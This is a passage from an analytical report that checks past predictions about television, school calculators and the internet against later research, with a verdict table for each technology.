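The studies also compared television with different alternatives. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared it with no television, when it mostly replaced radio and play. Hernæs and colleagues compared a public channel with a public channel plus commercial ones. They attribute the harm to light entertainment crowding out more stimulating activities, and in an earlier version Hernæs used time diaries to show that television displaced reading more among boys than among girls. Himmelweit and colleagues had seen something similar when Britain's commercial channel opened. Children with both channels watched for no longer than before, but the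 child audience for information programs and documentaries fell from 48 percent to 13 percent because something lighter was now always on.

Both sets of results also suggest that television most helped children who had the fewest chances to learn at home. The American gains were largest in disadvantaged families, and the Norwegian losses seem to have been largest among boys from educated ones. An English-language comedy could teach new words to a four-year-old whose parents spoke only Spanish, but it probably taught less to a child whose parents would otherwise have read to her.

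### Votes

Murrow feared that entertainment would cut people off from public affairs. Matthew Gentzkow tested a similar idea in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), again using the different dates at which television reached American cities. He found that television reduced turnout and accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total decline since the 1950s. When a station opened, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. The effect on turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered in detail and television hardly covered.

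That pattern makes the explanation convincing, because if television had simply made people lazy, it should have reduced turnout about as much in presidential elections. The effect was also the opposite of what happened with radio, which had brought more federal relief money to counties where more people could listen. Like the radio studies, though, this one does not measure effects television had on politics everywhere at once, such as those of showing the whole country the civil rights protests.

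Sarnoff's remark about candidates' looks also has some support. Gabriel Lenz and Chappell Lawson, in *Looking the Part* (2011), found that good-looking candidates gained most among voters who watched a lot of television and knew little about politics.

Commercial television in Italy seems to have affected politics even though it carried almost no political programming. Silvio Berlusconi's private channels, which showed films, game shows and soap operas, spread unevenly across the country in the early 1980s. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared towns that could receive the channels before 1985 with towns that got them later. When Berlusconi first ran in 1994, his party won about one percentage point more of the vote in the towns with early access, and the difference lasted for five elections.

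Perhaps viewers simply liked the man who owned their favorite channels. But people who had watched the channels as children also did worse on tests of basic skills as adults and were less involved in civic life, which is closer to the Norwegian result. One percentage point of the vote is small, but it is a surprising effect for game shows to have ten years later. It is also hard to explain with Postman's theory, which treated such programs as the harmless part of television.

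### Families and neighbors in poorer countries

The American critics judged television in a rich country with plenty of newspapers, libraries and cinemas. Television arrived later in much of the world, often in places where people had few other ways to see how strangers lived.

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, in *The Power of TV* (2009), followed women in 180 Indian villages for three years, during which about twenty of the villages got cable. Women in those villages became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Some may have learned from television what to tell an interviewer without changing their beliefs, but that can't easily explain the fall in births. The larger weakness is that the result depends on so few villages.

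Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea had far more data for Brazil. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), they studied how birth rates changed as Rede Globo, the network that made most of the country's evening soap operas, gradually spread. Of the leading female characters under 50 in these dramas, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Once an area could receive the network, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or about 5 percent of the average. Parents in these areas were also more likely to name their babies after characters, which suggests that the dramas themselves had an effect, beyond giving people something to do in the evening.

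Whether lower fertility is a benefit depends on the values of the person judging, though these women chose it and the effect was strongest among the poor. The change came through the kind of program that American critics considered worthless.

In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), Benjamin Olken found that television weakened social life in villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains there block some channels in some villages but not in others. For each extra channel a village could receive, it had about 7 percent fewer social groups, and adults attended about 11 percent fewer group meetings. People took part less in informal savings clubs and local projects, and said they trusted others less. However, villages with better reception were no worse governed. Their public meetings involved as much discussion, and officials stole no more from a road-building project.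 So television did take people away from their neighbors, as White expected, but it didn't do the damage to public life that one might have predicted.

### Scoring the verdicts

The critics were right that television would take time from other activities and that commercial stations would crowd out serious coverage of politics, but mostly wrong about the effects on children's minds. Neither they nor Sarnoff predicted that television would help the children of immigrants with their reading, or that soap operas would change how many children Brazilian women had, though the critics couldn't easily have foreseen those effects.

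The cutoff is 1980, about a generation after most American homes had a set. Sarnoff's hope that television would raise the nation's taste in drama and art scores "no", because Schramm and colleagues found little sign of this and commercial programming still emphasized entertainment. He had made his hopes conditional on "proper use", but his own company ran the largest network, so he can't blame the result on how others used television. The evidence for the two British verdicts comes from Himmelweit and colleagues and covers only a few years of viewing.

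Every judgment on television's net effect is undecided, including those about the United States, where radio scored as a net good. American families were as eager to buy televisions as radios, but television's measured harms are larger than radio's, and some fall on people other than the viewer. For example, everyone is affected when informed citizens stop voting. Critics such as Van Horne also thought that viewers were choosing badly for themselves, and the fact that viewers kept watching doesn't show whether those critics were right.

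| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 1938 (neither) | More of each day goes to distant sounds and images | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| | Images come to seem more real than life | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Sarnoff, 1939 (favorable) | Television becomes the main source of entertainment and news | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
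| | Looks and showmanship count for more in politics | Yes | Yes | Same verdict, counted once |
| | National taste in drama and art rises | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Van Horne, about 1950 (hostile) | Book reading gives way to viewing | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| | Literacy falls | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Marsh, 1950 (hostile) | Americans become less intelligent | No | No | Undecided |
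| British critics, 1954 (hostile) | Children become passive | No | No | Undecided |
| | Tiredness harms schoolwork | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| British optimists, 1954 (favorable) | Children's interests widen | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| | Children take up hobbies | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Murrow, 1958 (conditional) | Entertainment cuts viewers off from public affairs | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
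| Schramm and colleagues, 1961 (conditional) | Most children neither much harmed nor much helped | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

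## Pocket calculators in schools

The dispute over pocket calculators was much narrower than the one over television. It was almost entirely about what children would learn in mathematics lessons once a cheap machine could do the arithmetic for them.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) reports that the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged classroom use of calculators in 1974, when a simple one still cost nearly $50. A 1970s magazine article by Pendleton described Conrad, a second grader in Washington who had used his father's calculator to work out that he was 1 billion, 296 million seconds old. He was seven years and three months old, or about 229 million seconds, so his answer was more than five times too large, but the article didn't mention the error. It also described parents who complained that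 calculators were undermining the basics, and manufacturers who wanted one in every classroom.

In 1976 Marilyn Suydam, a specialist in mathematics education at Ohio State University, reviewed the evidence on calculators in schools for the National Science Foundation. About a quarter of American classrooms had calculators by then. She found 24 studies, most of them small, short and poorly designed, and could conclude only that calculators "may or may not facilitate particular types of achievement". She also listed educators' arguments for and against calculators.

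Teachers were more favorable than parents, but many had doubts. Most Alberta teachers who answered a questionnaire from their mathematics journal considered the calculator valuable, according to Delta-K's *Editor's Report on Calculator Questionnaire* (1977). In a 1979 American survey, 54 percent of educators wanted schools to put more emphasis on calculators, compared with 36 percent of parents and school board members, according to Suydam's *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (1981). Large majorities of both groups wanted children to learn written methods first. Of 194 Missouri teachers interviewed in 1979, 84 percent thought children should have calculators available in school, but 43 percent expected them to weaken pupils' ability to compute.

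In April 1980 the NCTM recommended that "mathematics programs must take full advantage of the power of calculators and computers" in every grade. It accepted that young children should learn number concepts largely without them. It also said that some computational skills would become less important, which meant changing what schools taught as well as how they taught it.

Suydam (1982), in *The Use of Calculators in Pre-College Education*, described fears about calculators in school as infrequent. This proved premature in April 1986, when teachers protested as the NCTM met to refine its policy, carrying signs such as "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained" (Education Week, 1986). Their leader, John Saxon, an Oklahoma publisher of back-to-basics textbooks, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* that children who got calculators too early would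 see them as "a magic box" and resist the hard practice that gives people a sense of number. He accepted calculators in high school. His textbook business gave him a commercial interest in the argument, as the calculator manufacturers also had.

The NCTM also asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse calculators in classes and examinations. Several had deep reservations, and the question caused the longest debate of their 1988 meeting, according to *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say* (Mathis, 1988). But Anthony Ralston, a mathematics professor who chaired a national task force on the curriculum, said that year that there was "just as much knowing through doing with calculators" as with pencil and paper, and that schools should develop reasoning instead of skills that a machine performs faster, Education Week (1988) reported.

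### Four claims to test

Opponents claimed that pupils would lose arithmetic skills. Supporters claimed that pupils would enjoy mathematics more and would get better at solving problems because they would spend less time on long calculations. *Calculators A Review* (1977) reprinted an NCTM committee's list of nine reasons for using calculators, starting with encouraging pupils to be inquisitive.

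Fewer people claimed that calculators would widen the gap between strong and weak pupils, but a short 1982 review by Neubauer implied it. He concluded that calculators helped average and above-average pupils with problem solving but were no use to weaker ones. The Missouri teachers, by contrast, generally thought slow pupils should have calculators, because those pupils would probably never learn to compute otherwise.

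### What the trials found

Researchers tested these claims in controlled trials. *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement* describes a 1976 trial with 171 sixth graders. Pupils who used calculators did better in computation and concepts than pupils who used only pencil and paper, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ. Ten pupils in the control group admitted using calculators at home, but excluding them did not change the results.

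By 1982 Suydam had collected 75 studies comparing classes with and without calculators in otherwise ordinary lessons. She judged 79 percent of them favorable, meaning that the calculator pupils scored as high as the others or higher. Counting studies in this way is unreliable because most were small. For example, only about one-sixth of the studies of attitudes found a significant improvement, but this doesn't show that calculators had no effect. If they improved attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 30 pupils in each group would detect the improvement only about one time in eight.

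A *meta-analysis* avoids this problem by averaging the effects across studies. For each study, the researcher calculates an effect size:

effect size = (average score with calculators − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

Two meta-analyses provide most of the evidence. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) pooled 54 newer ones. The table gives their main results as reported in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for an English education charity. The number of studies behind each average is in parentheses.

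| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart, 1986 | Ellington, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, test without calculators | +0.14 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, test with calculators | +0.64 (29) | +0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33) | +0.22 (12) |
| Attitudes to mathematics | +0.19 (56) | +0.20 (12) |

The fear that pupils would lose their arithmetic skills was wrong on average. The effect was −0.02 standard deviations, which puts the average pupil who used calculators at the 49th percentile of those who didn't. The hoped-for gains did occur but were modest, at 0.2 standard deviations, which moves an average pupil to about the 58th percentile.

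Hembree and Ellington were both doctoral students of Dessart, so their analyses share methods and assumptions. But the analyses cover different studies, and less sympathetic reviewers also found little harm. Dennis Roberts reviewed 34 studies in 1980 and found gains in computation in about half of the elementary school studies, but little sign that calculators improved attitudes or the understanding of concepts.

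### Calculators in the test

The results depended most on whether pupils could use calculators in the test. When they could, part of their gain came from the calculator itself. They still had to choose the right operation and press the right keys, but they could get a correct product without being able to multiply.

The results that show whether children can calculate unaided are those from tests without calculators, where the effect is close to zero. People who agree with Ralston that schools should teach what people will need alongside their machines can also count the larger gains on tests that allowed calculators. English ministers later banned calculators from the national tests at the end of primary school. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* compares this to spelling tests, which children take without a dictionary even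 though they should know how to use one.

The effect of calculators on the gap between strong and weak pupils also depends on whether the test allows them. In Hembree's analysis, calculators narrowed the gap when pupils could use them in the test, because pupils of low and average ability improved at computation and the strongest pupils did not. In tests without calculators, low attainers who had used them did slightly worse (−0.11), but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Ellington found that the written skills of low-ability pupils improved. *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports a later study of elementary schools, which found that calculators made no difference to pupils who understood multiplication and harmed those who struggled with it. The evidence doesn't settle whether calculators widen the gap.

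### Age and teaching

Hembree and Dessart found one clear exception to their favorable results. Fourth graders who had used calculators did worse on tests taken without them, by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put an average pupil at about the 44th percentile. That figure is based on only seven studies. One possible reason is that fourth graders are still learning written methods and lose more by skipping practice. Very few studies covered children in kindergarten through second grade, the age group that included Conrad.

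International test results from 2007 show a similar pattern. Nine- and ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it, but thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds scored higher where use was unrestricted than where it was banned. Comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence than trials. Hodgen and colleagues concluded that primary pupils shouldn't use calculators every day and that older pupils should have freer access.

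The best evidence on teaching comes from the Calculator-Aware Number project in English primary schools. Its teachers taught children to break numbers into parts and calculate in their heads, and let them decide when to use a calculator. A follow-up study compared children who had learned this way throughout primary school with children at other schools. The project children understood arithmetic better, were more fluent in it and used calculators less often.

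Teachers can also show pupils how to check a calculator's answer by estimating. Conrad could have rounded his age to 7 years of 400 days, of about 100,000 seconds each, and got 280 million seconds. He would then have known that 1,296 million was wrong.

### What short trials cannot show

Most trials tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended. Too few tested them again later to show whether the gains lasted or whether a small loss grew. This matters because later mathematics depends on earlier skills. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Foundations for Success* (2008), written for the US government, argues that understanding, fluency with procedures and quick recall of facts reinforce one another. If so, a child who becomes a little less fluent at nine might have more trouble with algebra at fourteen, and a trial lasting a few weeks would miss that effect.

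The trials also mostly tested a smaller change than the one the reformers wanted. In a typical comparison, both groups studied the same material, and the pupils had already spent years practicing on paper. Such a comparison can show what happens when a sixth-grade class gets calculators, but not what would happen to children who never practiced long division because their schools had dropped it, with new textbooks and examinations to match.

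By 1982, Suydam had counted 33 studies of calculators used with specially written lessons. None found harm, and about half found significant gains. But because the lessons and the calculators came together, nobody could tell which had helped. The English project has the same limitation. That may not matter much to a school deciding whether to adopt both, but it matters for judging the calculator itself.

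### Why this dispute was easier to settle

Both sides had the same narrow aim, for children to learn mathematics, and largely accepted the same measure of it. Saxon's supporters and the NCTM's supporters both pointed to higher standardized test scores. Trials were also easy to run, because calculators were cheap and few people objected if a class went without them for a few weeks.

The results also reduced the need to weigh different kinds of gains and losses against each other. If calculators had greatly improved problem solving but badly damaged arithmetic, people would have had to decide which mattered more, as they do with television's effects on voting and entertainment. Because arithmetic barely suffered on average, people who care mostly about written calculation and those who care mostly about reasoning can both accept calculators in ordinary lessons. The remaining disagreement is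 about calculator use by young children and how much written practice schools can safely drop.

### Five verdicts

The scores in the sheet use evidence up to 2018, about a generation after the last of these verdicts, and cover only pupils' learning of mathematics and their attitudes to it. The parents and the NCTM are scored on the average across grades, because they were talking about schools in general. Saxon's prediction is scored only on elementary schools, where the evidence is mixed. Ralston wanted calculators to replace much of the written practice, which the trials didn't test.

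| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining parents, 1970s (hostile) | Pupils lose basic arithmetic | No | No | No |
| NCTM, 1974–80 (favorable) | Pupils solve problems better | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| | Pupils like mathematics more | Yes | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Neubauer, 1982 (mixed) | Weaker pupils fall further behind | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
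| Saxon, 1986–87 (hostile to early use) | Young children fail to develop a sense of number | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ralston, 1988 (favorable) | Pupils learn as much arithmetic with calculators as with pencils | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

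## The internet

People in the calculator dispute agreed on a goal and could run trials to see whether calculators helped meet it. Predictions about the internet ranged from shopping to world peace, and no researcher could withhold the internet from a whole society for comparison.

The internet reached the general public between 1993 and 1995, and two of the people who made that possible disagreed about what it was for. Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer at a physics laboratory in Geneva, had created the World Wide Web to link documents on different computers so that scientists could build on one another's work. In early 1993 Marc Andreessen, an undergraduate at the University of Illinois, posted Mosaic, a web browser that showed pictures as well as text. According to Book and Frontani, Berners-Lee feared that pictures would clog the network and that people would use a serious medium for fun. Andreessen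 wanted a mass audience. The commercial browser he launched in October 1994 had 1.1 million users within ten months.

### 244 predictions in print

Book and Frontani and a team of students at Elon University collected 244 predictions from this period, following the procedure Pool had used for the telephone. They searched a newspaper database for "Internet" and older terms such as "information superhighway", together with words like "predict" and "forecast". Their main sources were The New York Times and Wired, which was founded in 1993. They also used Time, Newsweek, other newspapers and *Being Digital* (1995), a bestseller by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT's Media Lab.

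When they sorted the predictions into Pool's four types, the mix was not significantly different from his, though internet predictions leaned somewhat more toward uses than toward changes in society. The subjects differed more, with most of Pool's telephone predictions being about economics, while the internet ones were more often about the free exchange of ideas, closer to what people had said about printing.

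Although the researchers declined to grade the predictions, they conclude that the successful ones "far outweigh what is absent". This is a kind of grade, and they give no count to support it. They compare the successful predictions with subjects that nobody raised, such as email's effect on the postal service, and leave out the predictions that failed. Their list of missing subjects is also unreliable. It includes spam, which they say only one prediction mentioned, but they quote at least two that did.

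The collection's sources also favored enthusiasts. Wired hired experts to write about other experts, and often about themselves. A search for "predict" and "forecast" finds people who present themselves as forecasters but misses, for example, a worried parent. Most of the doubters in the collection were reporters adding a skeptical line to a story.

A few predictions included numbers that can be checked. Vinton Cerf, one of the network's designers, predicted in 1992 that 100 million Americans would be online by the end of the decade. Pew found 52 percent of adults online in 2000, or about 109 million people. Cerf later predicted 300 million users worldwide, while Negroponte guessed one billion. The actual figure in 2000 was about 361 million, according to Quartz. Dave Chalk, an industry expert, expected 5 percent of retail purchases to happen online by then, but the actual share was about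 1 percent.

Some predictions about society were more pessimistic. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, said the technology was widening the gap between rich and poor, and would widen it much further if nobody intervened. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, described a worst case in which networks fostered "addiction to a new generation of electronic narcotics". Stewart Baker, an industry expert, thought the greatest threat to privacy would be what people chose to reveal about themselves.

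### Negroponte and Barlow

Negroponte made the broadest hopeful case. In the closing pages of *Being Digital*, he argued that digital technology would triumph because it decentralized, globalized, harmonized and empowered. He wrote that children online were growing up free of old prejudices because distance no longer limited their friendships, and that the technology could draw people into "greater world harmony". In *Being Global*, he said that worldwide access for children and poorer nations would lead to "global understanding and peace".

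He was right about access to information, his main reason for optimism. His prediction of harmony, which Carty had also made about the telephone and radio, has been no more accurate. Russia and Ukraine have been at war since 2014, even though tens of millions of their people were online and could easily read one another's posts.

John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for freedom online. In February 1996, furious about a new American law that restricted indecent language on the internet, he wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no moral right to rule the internet and no means of enforcement that its users needed to fear. He said seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, were trying to keep out "the virus of liberty". He thought their barriers might work for a short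 time, but not once the whole world was connected. He hoped that the new society online would be more humane and fair than the one governments had made.

The American restrictions did fail, but it was the Supreme Court, itself part of the government, that struck them down in 1997 as a violation of free speech. In China, where no court intervened, the state built a system that still blocks foreign sites and removes unwelcome posts. Barlow stood by the declaration twenty years later (Greenberg, 2016, *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*).

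### Two skeptics who are often misread

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for catching a computer hacker, published the best-known attack on such hopes in Newsweek in February 1995. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no computer network would change the way government works. He also mocked Negroponte's prediction that people would buy books and newspapers over the internet. He based his argument on the internet as it was then. He had searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar for fifteen minutes without finding it, and when a candidate in a wealthy New York county posted all his position papers online, fewer than 30 voters logged in.

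Stoll's essay didn't predict that the internet would fail, though it has become famous for doing so. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* says the essay predicted that the internet would die after 1996, and quotes it as saying that hardware and software would "top out" in the mid-1990s. Neither claim appears in the essay, which The Hustle reprints in full below its introduction. Quartz also reports that Stoll declared the internet would fail. Stoll began by saying that he had enjoyed two decades online, and most of his predictions were about how much the internet would change. He thought newspapers, shops, schools and governments would carry on much as before.

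He was badly wrong about newspapers and shops, as he later admitted. He was right that a good teacher is hard to replace and that the internet would be full of unreliable information. He also made one claim about a specific harm, that networks "isolate us from one another".

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, the economist Paul Krugman (1998) argued that forecasters usually expect too much of technology. By his count, only about a third of the hundred innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn had called very likely in 1967 had arrived. Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 its economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He didn't say whether that impact would be good or bad.

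Krugman's prediction about the internet's growth was completely wrong, as he has conceded, but he still defends part of his prediction about its economic impact. Twenty-five years later, he compared productivity growth over successive 25-year periods and found no great boom after the internet's rise. He added that washing machines may have changed households as much as broadband did. This is a reasonable argument against the claim that the internet would transform the economy more than any earlier technology. It doesn't support his original claim that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, because the washing machine was much more important than the fax.

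### Dewar's argument from printing

James Dewar, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute in California, based his prediction about the internet on history instead of the network's state at the time. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, Dewar (1998) argued that printing was the first technology to let one person reach very many people quickly, and that networked computers were the first to let many people reach many others. He thought no other change in communication was as important as these two. Because printing had transformed Europe, he expected the internet to have similarly profound effects.

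He supported the comparison by matching changes printing had made in how people handled knowledge with changes he expected from the internet. Printing had let publishers collect corrections from readers and issue better editions, and the internet would let many people correct a single text continually. Indexes had made books searchable, and full-text search would go much further. Copyright had grown out of printing, and he thought it would not work on networks, though nobody knew what would replace it.

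Dewar's most distinctive prediction was that the internet's unintended consequences would outweigh the intended ones. Erasmus had wanted a cleaner Bible and Copernicus better astronomical tables, but their work led to the Reformation and a new picture of the universe. Something similar had already happened with ARPANET, the US Defense Department network that opened in 1969 and grew into the internet. Its builders wanted researchers to share distant computers, but by its second year people were using it mostly for mail. Dewar expected the internet's full effects to take decades to appear.

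Dewar also concluded from the comparison with printing that the internet should be left as unregulated as possible. He argued that countries that suppressed printing had fallen behind, so its advantages must have outweighed its disadvantages. This is the weakest part of the paper. England licensed its printers for most of the seventeenth century and was still a center of the Scientific Revolution. Dewar relied heavily on Eisenstein's history, which he noted contains little about printing's harms, and he described his own method as an "aggressive search for parallels", which is a poor way to notice differences. He acknowledged that the work was speculative and had taken four weeks.

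His only numerical forecasts were too low. He projected that 30 percent of American households would be connected by 2010, but more than half of American adults were online by 2000.

### The internet paradox

Stoll's claim about isolation was tested sooner than most predictions are. In 1995 and 1996 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh, and software recorded how much each person used them. *Internet paradox* (1998) reported on 169 people in 73 of the households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more became less involved with other people, lonelier and somewhat more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate, which normally does them good.

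The result alarmed people. A commentary at the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, suggested that the finding could devastate the technology industry if people accepted it as fact.

The finding had weaknesses from the start. The families chose how much to go online, so something else could have made the heavier users lonelier. They also began with unusually strong social ties, which gave them more to lose, and few of their friends and relatives had internet access yet.

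*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001; published in a journal in 2002) reported on 208 of the same people up to three years after they first went online. Most of the harm had disappeared. Heavier use was associated with rising depression in the first period but falling depression in the second, and it no longer predicted loneliness. Only the link with stress remained. The participants may have learned to use the internet better, or it may have become more useful as their friends joined. Because the study followed the same people over time, it couldn't separate these two explanations.

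The team also recruited about 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. According to *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), they tried to run a true experiment, giving free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. The experiment failed within six months because 84 percent of those given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94 percent of those given free service. The researchers had to compare heavier and lighter users instead.

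This time the heavier users' social circles grew more, and they saw friends and relatives in person more often. They also trusted people slightly more, though they knew a little less about Pittsburgh. Television was the only home activity that declined as people went online, so an hour online often replaced an hour of viewing. But while extraverts gained, introverts did worse, and those who used the internet a lot became lonelier. The researchers described this pattern as the rich getting richer.

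The second study shows how quickly a careful measurement can go out of date when the technology and its users are changing. The 1998 result was the best evidence available in 1999. The second study had the same difficulty with cause and effect as the first, so it doesn't prove that the internet was good for social life.

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), his book on the decline of American clubs, churches and neighborly ties, the political scientist Robert Putnam worried about shallow contacts with strangers online. But he pointed out that the decline had begun decades before the internet, so the internet could not have caused it. He expected that the internet could help reverse the decline but would not do so automatically, and that prediction has held up. Later surveys also suggest that Stoll's fear should be taken seriously. Kannan and Veazie (2023), in *US trends in social isolation, social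 engagement, and companionship*, found that Americans spent about 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 34 in 2019. The internet is a plausible cause, but so are longer commutes, smaller families and better television.

### Public debate and trust in government

Negroponte had looked forward to a personalized newspaper, the "Daily Me", but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered it a danger. In *Republic.com* (2001) he argued that democracy needs citizens to come across topics and opinions they didn't choose, and that people who filtered everything would drift into like-minded groups and grow more extreme. Of 60 political websites he examined, only 9 linked to sites with opposing views.

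Links are a weak guide to what people read. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011) used data on Americans' actual browsing. The share of conservatives in the audience was 7.5 percentage points higher at the news sites conservatives visited than at the sites liberals visited. The gap was 10.4 points for national newspapers and 39.4 for the people with whom Americans talked about politics. Most readers spent most of their time on a few big sites that attracted both sides. Sunstein's warning depended on people filtering far more than they did on the web of 2009, so it had barely been tested by the time social media took over much of the distribution of news.

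The internet's effect on how people see their governments is better established. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of the spread of 3G mobile internet across 2,232 regions between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage arrived. In Europe, parties in power lost votes and populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not.

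Whether the fall in approval is a harm depends on whether the governments deserved approval. As an optimist would have hoped, people in regions with coverage became more aware of corruption after real scandals, such as the leak of the Panama Papers. The rise of populist parties is harder to welcome unless one agrees with them. The study also bears on Barlow's prediction, because approval fell only in countries where the government didn't censor the internet, which suggests that censorship worked elsewhere.

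### Jobs and what people would pay

Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the undersea cables that brought much faster connections to the African coast. Across 12 countries, they compared changes in employment between towns on the existing land network, which benefited when a cable landed, and towns that weren't on it. Employment rose by between 3 and 13 percent in the connected places, depending on the survey, with little sign that the jobs had moved from elsewhere. Skilled occupations gained most, but people with little schooling gained too, which counts against Dertouzos's fear for poor countries. The study measures only the effect of moving from slow to fast internet, so it leaves out any effect the slow connections had already had.

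Most of what people do online is free, so it barely appears in economic statistics. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. By varying the sum, they could estimate the price at which half the people would give in. For a year without the service in 2017, the medians included:

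| Service | Median payment to go without it for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |

These sums are much larger than what anyone pays, but they probably overstate the internet's benefit compared with a world that never had it. A person who loses search in 2017 loses it while everyone else keeps it, when employers and shops assume that everyone has it and most printed directories are gone. In a world without the internet, people would have kept using libraries, travel agents and the telephone for some of the same purposes. Most of the choices were also hypothetical. Even if the true figures were a tenth as large, the benefit would be substantial, and social media would account for only a small part of it.

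### Well-being and the young

In large surveys, people who have or use the internet mostly report higher well-being. *A multiverse analysis of the associations between internet use and well-being* (Vuorre and Przybylski, 2024) used answers from 2.4 million people in 168 countries between 2006 and 2021. Because results can depend on the choice of measures and adjustments, the researchers ran 33,792 versions of the analysis. People with internet access or use reported significantly higher well-being in 84.9 percent of them and significantly lower well-being in 0.4 percent. The main group of exceptions involved how women aged 15 to 24 felt about their local communities. The people compared may differ in many other ways, so the study can't establish that the internet made anyone happier, but it does make widespread, serious harm to the average user unlikely.

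An Italian study gives more reason for concern about the young. *Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) compared towns close to a major telephone exchange, which got broadband sooner, with towns farther away. The distance had not mattered for ordinary calls. Using records of all mental disorders diagnosed in Italian hospitals between 2001 and 2013, the study found that broadband increased diagnoses among young people, including depression and anxiety, but not among older people. Emergency and compulsory admissions, which patients don't choose, rose as well. This suggests that the increase was not only due to families seeking help more often because they had easier access to information. Hospitals see only the most severe cases, so the study doesn't show how broadband affected most young Italians.

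Most American internet users told Pew that the internet had been mostly good for society, but their share fell from 76 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2018. The share calling it mostly bad barely changed, from 15 to 14 percent, while the share who saw both good and bad rose from 8 to 15 percent. In 2018, 88 percent still said it had been mostly good for them personally. Users may rate the internet's effect on themselves more highly than its effect on society because they notice their own benefits and read about other people's harms, or because some of the harm falls on society in ways individual users don't feel.

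### Seven verdicts

This report judges the internet by its effects up to 2020, about a generation after most of the predictions. It counts the internet as a net good, but leaves television undecided. The internet raised employment as well as entertaining people, and Americans attribute most of its value to search, email and maps. That value would remain even if social media were worthless. The judgment would be closer if it counted only young people, but the Italian evidence doesn't show that it would be reversed.

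Stoll and Krugman mainly made claims about how large the internet's effects would be, so their judgments on whether it would do more good than harm are undecided. Putnam and Sunstein said the answer depended on how people used it. None of the seven plainly predicted more harm than good, so the three correct judgments in the last column all come from optimists.

| Verdict | Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
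|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negroponte, 1995 (favorable) | Ordinary people gain access to a worldwide store of information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | The world becomes more harmonious | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |
| Stoll, 1995 (size claim) | Newspapers, shops and government carry on much as before | No | No | Undecided |
| | People become more isolated | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
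| Barlow, 1996 (favorable) | Governments fail to control what people read and write online | No | No | Yes |
| Dewar, 1998 (favorable) | Effects reach throughout society | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| | Unintended effects outweigh intended ones | Undecided | Undecided | Same verdict, counted once |
| Krugman, 1998 (size claim) | Growth slows and the economic effect stays as small as the fax machine's | No | No | Undecided |
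| Putnam, 2000 (conditional) | The internet does not by itself restore civic life | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sunstein, 2001 (conditional) | Filtering divides citizens into like-minded groups | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

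## Social media

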